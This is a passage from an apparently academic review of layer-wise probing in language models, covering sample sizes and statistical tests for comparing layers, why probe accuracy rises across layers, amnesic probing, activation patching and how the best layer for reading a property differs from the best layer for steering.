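Even with many examples, a study can establish a climb and leave the peak uncertain. *It's How You Ask* (2026) probes for whether a prompt uses wording associated with women or with men, with 2,068 prompts and five folds. Accuracy is about 0.50 at layer 0, 0.962 at layer 1 and 0.988 at layer 5, and it stays above 0.960 through layer 28. The climb from layer 0 is far too large to be noise. (The low starting point is puzzling, because the probes average over all tokens and the two versions of a prompt differ in wording, but that is a question about the baseline and not about sampling.)

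The difference between layers 1 and 5 is also statistically significant. The probes misclassify about 79 prompts at layer 1 and 25 at layer 5. Even if they never fail on the same prompt, McNemar's test gives a $p$ below 0.000001. But a probe with an accuracy of 0.985 at another layer would misclassify only about six more prompts than the one at layer 5, and the difference would be significant only if the layer 5 probe were right on every prompt that the other probe classified correctly. When the study analyses prompts with women's and men's names separately, accuracy peaks at layers 5 and 7. It therefore means little that the probe for wording and a probe for the gender of the name both peak at layer 5.

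It is often better to report a range of layers than a single best layer. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) probes for the difference between idiomatic and conventional sentences, and reports a maximum accuracy of 0.975 between layers 12 and 16 in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma-3-1B, accuracy is highest at layer 0, at 0.85, and generally declines from there. The contrast between Llama's rise and Gemma's decline is the same whether layer 13 or layer 15 scores highest in Llama.

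More examples make the peak easier to locate, but only for a given method of extracting vectors from the activations. *Where meaning lives* (2026) finds that the apparent location of a word's properties depends on this method, much as Batra and colleagues found for whole texts. Across methods, however, the last layer is rarely the best, and properties tied to the word form tend to peak earlier than properties of meaning.

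### How many examples a comparison needs

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, ask how many examples a study should plan to collect to distinguish two combinations of task, representation and probe. Their framework covers comparisons between layers, because two layers of the same model are two representations.

They estimate statistical power, which is the probability that a test will detect a real difference, and aim for at least 0.8. To do this, they repeatedly draw samples from the test results of two probes, run McNemar's test on each sample, and count how often it is significant. These are three of their comparisons:

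| Comparison | Typical gap in points | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and a copy damaged by training on scrambled text | 13 | 256 are enough |
| BERT and fixed word vectors, for tense | 3 | 1,024 are too few, 4,096 are enough |
| Linear and MLP probes on BERT, for swapped words | 1 | 16,384 are too few |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the last comparison gives no evidence of a real difference and that collecting more data for it would be pointless.

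A standard approximation gives similar numbers without a simulation. If exactly one of two probes is right on a fraction $d$ of the examples, and their accuracies differ by $\delta$, detecting that difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level requires about $7.85\,d/\delta^2$ independent examples.

| Gap in points | Examples if $d$ = 0.15 | Examples if $d$ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 240 |
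| 5 | 470 | 940 |
| 3 | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 2 | 2,900 | 5,900 |

For a gap of three points, both answers fall between 1,024 and 4,096, as in Zhu and colleagues' simulation. The table assumes that the researcher picked the two layers in advance and that the probes would hardly change with new training data. A study with 100 prompts would probably detect a rise of more than ten points but would be unlikely to detect a three-point rise.

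Zhu and colleagues also recommend training-set sizes based on a theoretical bound, and here their paper appears to contain an error. The bound depends on the number of different probes that the computer can represent. A probe on a vector of $D$ numbers has $D+1$ weights. They store each weight in 32 bits, so it can take $2^{32}$ values, and the number of possible probes is $2^{32(D+1)}$. The paper instead uses

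$$2^{32}\times(D+1).$$

For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the paper's incorrect count implies that a probe trained on 65,536 examples will almost certainly have an accuracy within 0.039 of the best possible, and that about 40,000 examples are enough to guarantee a margin of 0.05. With the correct count, the margin for 65,536 examples is 1.67, which guarantees nothing because two accuracies can't differ by more than 1. A margin of 0.05 would take about 73 million examples.

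Real probes need far fewer than 73 million examples, because the bound allows for the worst possible data. But the corrected bound can't support the recommended sample sizes. Those sizes were already unstable. For BERT and the fixed word vectors, they ranged from about 158,000 to 4.6 million depending on the size of the pilot study. The error doesn't affect the simulations, which don't use the bound.

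A researcher can run the same kind of simulation on a pilot study of two layers by drawing larger samples from its table of outcomes (in whole groups if the examples are related) and counting how often the test is significant. The main danger is choosing the two layers because they had the largest gap in the pilot, since this selection exaggerates the gap. The required number of examples is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so if the gap looks twice as large as it is, the study will have only a quarter of the examples it needs.

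## Whether a rising profile shows construction and use

In the running example, probe accuracy at the full stop rises from 60% at layer 8 to 86% at layer 20. Even if this rise is real and survives every baseline, it could have happened for reasons other than the fourth premise's explanation, that the blocks in between worked on determining whether the statements are true.

### Four ways for accuracy to rise

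| What the blocks between layers 8 and 20 did | What layer 8 already contained |
|---|---|
| Computed the property from its ingredients | The city and the country, but no verdict |
| Rewrote the property so that a linear probe can read it | A verdict at the full stop, in nonlinear form |
| Copied the property from another position | A readable verdict at another token, such as "France" |
| Reduced other variation along the property's direction | A verdict at the full stop, blurred by that variation |

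The first row describes what people usually mean by building up a representation, but it isn't sharply distinct from the second. In the exclusive-or example, the two features already determine the label, so one could describe the block that writes the product $ab$ as either computing the label or rewriting it. A nonlinear probe at the earlier layer can't show which description is right, because a probe that can multiply two features may compute the product itself.

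Copying is easier to detect. If a probe at "France" already reaches 86% at layer 8, the later rise at the full stop probably reflects the verdict being copied there. *Line of Sight* (2025) tested for copying in a model that takes in images and text by setting the residual stream at all image tokens to zero, one layer at a time. This was catastrophic in the early layers but had a negligible effect on the coherence of the model's text after layer 12, so the paper concludes that the image information has moved elsewhere by then. But coherence is a coarse measure, since a model could write fluent text while missing details it would have taken from the image tokens in later layers.

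The fourth row is easiest to see with numbers. Let $y$ be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Suppose the activation at the full stop has the component

$$s = y + n$$

along some direction $u$, where $n$ is normally distributed noise, unrelated to $y$, with a standard deviation of 1.5. No other direction helps to predict $y$. The best probe predicts "true" when $s$ is positive, and its accuracy is $\Phi(1/1.5)$, or 75%. Now a block adds $-\tfrac{2}{3}n$ along $u$. The noise shrinks to a standard deviation of 0.5, and accuracy rises to $\Phi(2)$, or 98%.

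The accuracy profile rises by 23 points even though the property's direction hasn't changed and the averages for true and false statements are still 1 and −1. A probe on the block's output alone would score 50%, because $-\tfrac{2}{3}n$ is independent of the label.

If another direction in the same vector carried $n$, a linear probe at the earlier layer could have subtracted it, given enough training examples. So the block must get $n$ from other positions or from a nonlinear function of the same vector. A researcher can check for this kind of rise by keeping the direction fixed and plotting, at each layer, the gap between the class averages and the spread within each class.

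### What each layer adds

The accuracy at a layer reflects everything that earlier blocks left in the residual stream. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, proposed to separate each layer's own gain from what it inherits. The simplest version is the difference between neighbouring accuracies. But a layer may lose some information while it gains other information, so they also used a form of conditional probing with the previous layer as the baseline:

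$$G_l = \mathrm{Acc}([x_l; x_{l-1}]) - \mathrm{Acc}(x_{l-1}).$$

They set negative gains to zero and divided each gain by the total, which gives every layer a share of the whole.

They tested seven 12-layer BERT models, each trained on a different language. Their probes were small neural networks, trained on data from 1,000 sentences. Two tasks were to predict a word's part of speech, one for words used with their most frequent tag and one for words used with a rarer tag. The other two were to find a word's parent (the word it depends on grammatically) and its grandparent. The table gives averages over the seven models.

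| Task | Layer with the highest accuracy | Layer with the largest gain | Share of the gain in layers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Rarer tag | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

Accuracy peaked in the early middle of the network, but most of the gain came in the first three layers. A word's vector can first include information about its neighbours at layer 1, and Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the most helpful features are surprisingly shallow. The rarer tags showed their largest gain earlier than the frequent ones, although Kunz and Kuhlmann had expected them to emerge later.

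These results varied a lot between models. Layer 1 contributed 44% of the gain for frequent tags in Finnish and nothing in German or Turkish. Kunz and Kuhlmann also warn that residual connections let information skip layers, so the measure becomes much less meaningful if readability goes up and down. Conditioning on the previous layer changed the shares by only about four to six percentage points on average, so the slope of an ordinary accuracy profile gives nearly the same result.

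Setting negative gains to zero also makes noise look like improvement in small datasets. In the earlier calculation with 100 statements, chance alone produced differences of about 1.4 points between neighbouring layers. With the negative differences set to zero, this noise adds an average of 0.56 points per layer. Over the running example's plateau from layer 20 to layer 32, that would total nearly seven points of apparent gain with no real improvement.

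### What a plateau can hide

Because each layer has its own probe, accuracy that stays flat from layer 20 to layer 32 has two possible explanations. The residual stream may carry the earlier result forward, or each block may replace the old encoding with one along a different direction.

We can distinguish these cases by testing each probe on other layers. Let $A(i,j)$ be the accuracy of a probe trained on layer $i$ and tested on held-out statements at layer $j$. The ordinary profile is the diagonal, $A(j,j)$. If the probe from layer 20 still scores 86% at layer 32, its direction still works there. If its accuracy falls to 50% at layer 32 while the diagonal stays at 86%, that direction no longer suffices.

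Accuracy can also fall for more mundane reasons. Later blocks may shift all the activations along the probe's direction, which makes its threshold wrong without changing the order of the scores. AUROC depends only on that order, so the shift doesn't affect it. Later blocks may also add noise along that same direction.

The test often gives different results in the two directions. Suppose that at layer 12 the two class means differ by 2 along a direction $u$, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Later blocks leave $u$ unchanged and add a difference of 6 between the class means along a perpendicular direction $v$.

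| | Tested on layer 12 | Tested on layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on layer 12 | 84% | 84% |
| Trained on layer 20 | 62% | 99.9% |

The early probe works equally well at both layers. The late probe relies mostly on $v$, which does not predict the label at layer 12. The asymmetry that *Is One Layer Enough?* found in transformers for tabular data is consistent with a network like this, which adds to a representation without discarding the old one.

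### Turning directions in Henry's studies

In the same example, the vectors between the class averages at layers 12 and 20 have a cosine of 0.32, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Comparing them would suggest that the direction had turned by about 70 degrees, although the original code is still there. Two preprints by James Henry, an independent researcher, report a lot of this kind of turning in real models. Both were published in May 2026 and heavily revised in August.

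Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, doesn't use probe accuracy. He measures the distance between the class averages relative to the total spread within the classes:

$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \bar h_A - \bar h_B\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B)}}.$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A$ is the variance of class $A$ summed over all dimensions. The measure needs no training and can keep growing after accuracy has reached 100%. But it treats every direction alike, while a probe can ignore irrelevant ones. In the noise example, if the other directions have a combined variance of 1,000, $S$ stays at 0.063 while accuracy rises from 75% to 98%. Henry points out that two layers with equal $S$ can differ in how well a classifier could separate the classes.

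He applied the measure to seven concepts, such as credibility and negation, in 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, using 250 pairs of texts for each concept. The curves often have several peaks. He cut each curve at the low points between peaks and found an average of 2.20 regions per concept and model.

The number of regions depends on how small a bump counts as a peak. In GPT-2 XL, a threshold of 10% of the curve's maximum gives one region for each of the seven concepts, while Henry's preferred threshold of 0.5% gives ten regions in total. The first version of the paper reported an average of 3.4. In the revision, Henry also reports that the data confirmed none of his seven advance predictions, including that concepts form in a consistent order across models. A single language model wrote all the text pairs, so the curves may partly reflect how that model expresses each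 concept.

Henry's *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracks the vector between the class averages in 29 models and for 17 concepts. The vectors at the first and last layers of a region have an average cosine of 0.285. Estimation error can lower a cosine, so Henry split the data in half at the peak layer in seven models and estimated the vector from each half. The two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970. He did not make this comparison at the start of a region, where the signal is probably weaker. But noise alone could explain the 0.285 only if the two estimates there had a cosine of about 0.04, so some of the change is probably real.

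The vector also keeps turning beyond the region that contains the peak. In the 598 cases where another layer follows the region, the average cosine between the vectors at the region's last layer and the next layer is 0.828. This comparison covers a single step, so it doesn't show whether a probe from the peak would still work at the end of the network. As the two-direction example shows, a cosine near 0.3 could mean that the code was replaced or that it was enlarged, and only testing whether probes transfer between layers can distinguish the two.

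### Removing or replacing the property

Even a property that the network demonstrably computed may have no effect on its output. Barez and colleagues point to amnesic probing as a way to bring causal evidence into probing studies. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, removed the direction it used, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until linear probes failed. With perpendicular directions $u_1,\dots,u_k$ of length 1, the altered activation is

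$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (h\cdot u_i)\,u_i.$$

The model then continues from $h'$, and the researchers check how well it predicts missing words. As a control, they also remove the same number of random directions, because deleting any part of an activation may do some damage. Elazar and colleagues found that a property's probe accuracy did not correlate with how much its removal hurt BERT's predictions.

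Removal can also mislead in two ways. The property may survive in a nonlinear form that linear probes can't find, so an unchanged output doesn't prove that the model ignores it. Or, if part of speech correlates with word frequency, removing part of speech may also remove some information about frequency, and the damage would then exaggerate the importance of grammar. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argued that probe-based removal can fail in both ways. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) measures both problems with probes that play no part in the intervention. One checks whether the target property changed (completeness), and another checks whether other properties stayed the same (selectivity).

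The effect of removing a concept direction also depends on the layer. Henry compared removal just after each region with removal at the region's peak, and removal after the region reduced the separation at the final layer more in 341 of 493 cases. But it had a larger effect than removal at other layers of matching depth in only 263 cases, about half. The advantage came from intervening late, which leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept.

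Activation patching replaces an activation instead of deleting part of it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B prompts that asked whether a statement was true. The statements came in pairs that differed in one name, so that one was true and the other false. They copied the activation at one token and one layer from one run into the other and measured the change in the model's preference for "true" over "false". In the middle layers, the activations with a large effect were those at the punctuation that ended the statement. This is direct evidence that the model uses what it stores there, and the model and task are very close to those in the running example.

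A patch copies the whole vector, though, including the name itself. Marks and Tegmark therefore also tried adding only the direction that separates true from false statements, and this changed the model's verdicts. The difference between the class averages had a stronger effect than the direction from logistic regression, although the two classified statements about equally well. So probe accuracy at a layer doesn't even show which of two directions has more effect on the model's output.

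More recently, *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar gap within a single truth probe. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Intervening on the features closest to the probe's direction flipped the model's behaviour in 6.1% of cases. Using activation statistics to help choose the features raised this to 17.6%.

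Patching results can also disagree with probe accuracy in either direction. In vision transformers trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probes could read the count accurately from the final layer's object tokens, but patching those tokens didn't affect the answer. Patching the object tokens in the middle layers changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. One plausible explanation is that each middle-layer token holds part of the information needed to compute the count, and the final-layer tokens keep a copy of the count after the model has sent it elsewhere.

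### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

Researchers often steer a model's behaviour by adding a direction to the residual stream, and they often choose the layer by probe accuracy. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this choice in three models that take in text, sound and images. They trained probes for five emotions on sounds or images and tested them on text. They measured steering by how much it raised a separate classifier's probability that the model's writing expressed the chosen emotion. Layer numbers here start at 0.

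| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

The probing and steering peaks are 7 to 10 layers apart. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to count a gap of five layers, or a correlation below 0.30, as a dissociation between reading and steering. All three models meet the gap criterion, but none meets the correlation criterion, so layers that are good for probing still tend to be somewhat better for steering.

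Their headline figure, a 26-fold difference in Qwen, compares steering at four layers together (+0.549 for joy) with steering at layer 27 alone (+0.021). Steering at layer 18 gave +0.152, about seven times the effect at layer 27, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.004 to +0.313. A separate sweep over all 28 layers is better evidence. The effect on joy peaked at layer 18 (+0.194) and was close to zero at both ends of the network. Layer 27 is the last layer, so no later block can respond to what the researchers add there. In MiniCPM, even steering at four layers changed joy by only 0.022, so the location of its steering peak may be noise.

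The best layer for steering is different when the aim is to produce a particular next word. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) studied Gemma-2-2B on tasks such as simple sums and continuing a list of weekdays. A trained linear probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. The logit lens was a better guide to where steering works. It applies the model's own final matrix to an intermediate vector and checks whether the correct token scores highest. Its accuracy was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24 (the last layer is 25).

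Steering at the layer where the logit lens did best achieved at least 99.7% of the largest possible effect in four of the five tasks, but only 0.1% in the fifth, geography. Since the best steering layers for all five tasks lie between 22 and 24, always steering at one fixed layer in that range might have worked about as well. Billa describes the information in earlier layers as nonlinearly encoded, but a linear probe can read it. A simpler description is that the information lies along directions that the final matrix doesn't turn into the right word.

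The best layers for steering are close to the output in Billa's results and further back in Wang and colleagues', so the best layer depends on the behaviour as well as the model. It also isn't necessarily where the model normally uses the information, because adding a direction can change the output even if the model's own computation never relies on that direction.

Steering at a single layer can also wrongly suggest that a direction doesn't matter. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered with probe weights at one layer, where its probes were near their best, and saw no change in behaviour. Probes at later layers showed that the steered change had disappeared within a few layers, which the paper attributes to self-repair by the model. When it steered a range of layers instead, the effect lasted to the output.

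A profile can't guide the choice of layer for an intervention when accuracy is at the ceiling at every layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model for images and text, had 100% accuracy at all 32 layers, with no variation across folds. The intervention had its largest effect at layer 5. Restricting the probe to the single axis used for the intervention narrowed the candidates to layers 0 to 15 but didn't single out layer 5.

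### The case for accuracy profiles

An accuracy profile takes little compute. The running example needs only 100 runs of the model, whereas Wang and colleagues generated 16,800 texts to sweep 28 layers. A profile can narrow such a sweep if the researcher treats it as a rough guide and tests a range of layers around and before the peak.

Wang and colleagues suggest a more specific use for probe accuracy, which is to predict the best layer for steering. In their formula, steering has an effect only where probe accuracy exceeds a threshold, and the effect shrinks as fewer layers remain. The formula predicted the best layer exactly in Qwen and to within one layer in Phi-4, but missed by nine in MiniCPM. They fitted two thresholds to each model to predict one number, so the successes are weak support. The idea is still sensible, because steering along a direction works only if the direction has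 a meaning at that layer and later blocks can act on it.

Linear readability is also a fact about the network, whether or not the network uses it. Each unit in an MLP begins by computing a weighted sum of its input, much as a linear probe does, so a single unit in the next block could detect a linearly readable property. Linear readability is also enough for some applications, such as the monitors that Wu and Wei study, which only have to recognise harmful or dishonest content in the activations. Barez and colleagues don't count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability because it generally gives no actionable understanding of the mechanism, but a monitor can work without that understanding.

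Causal tests also need probes, because patching can show that a token affects the answer without showing what the token contributes. In the counting models, the middle-layer tokens could have carried either the count or an intermediate signal, and only the probes' poor accuracy there suggested an intermediate signal.
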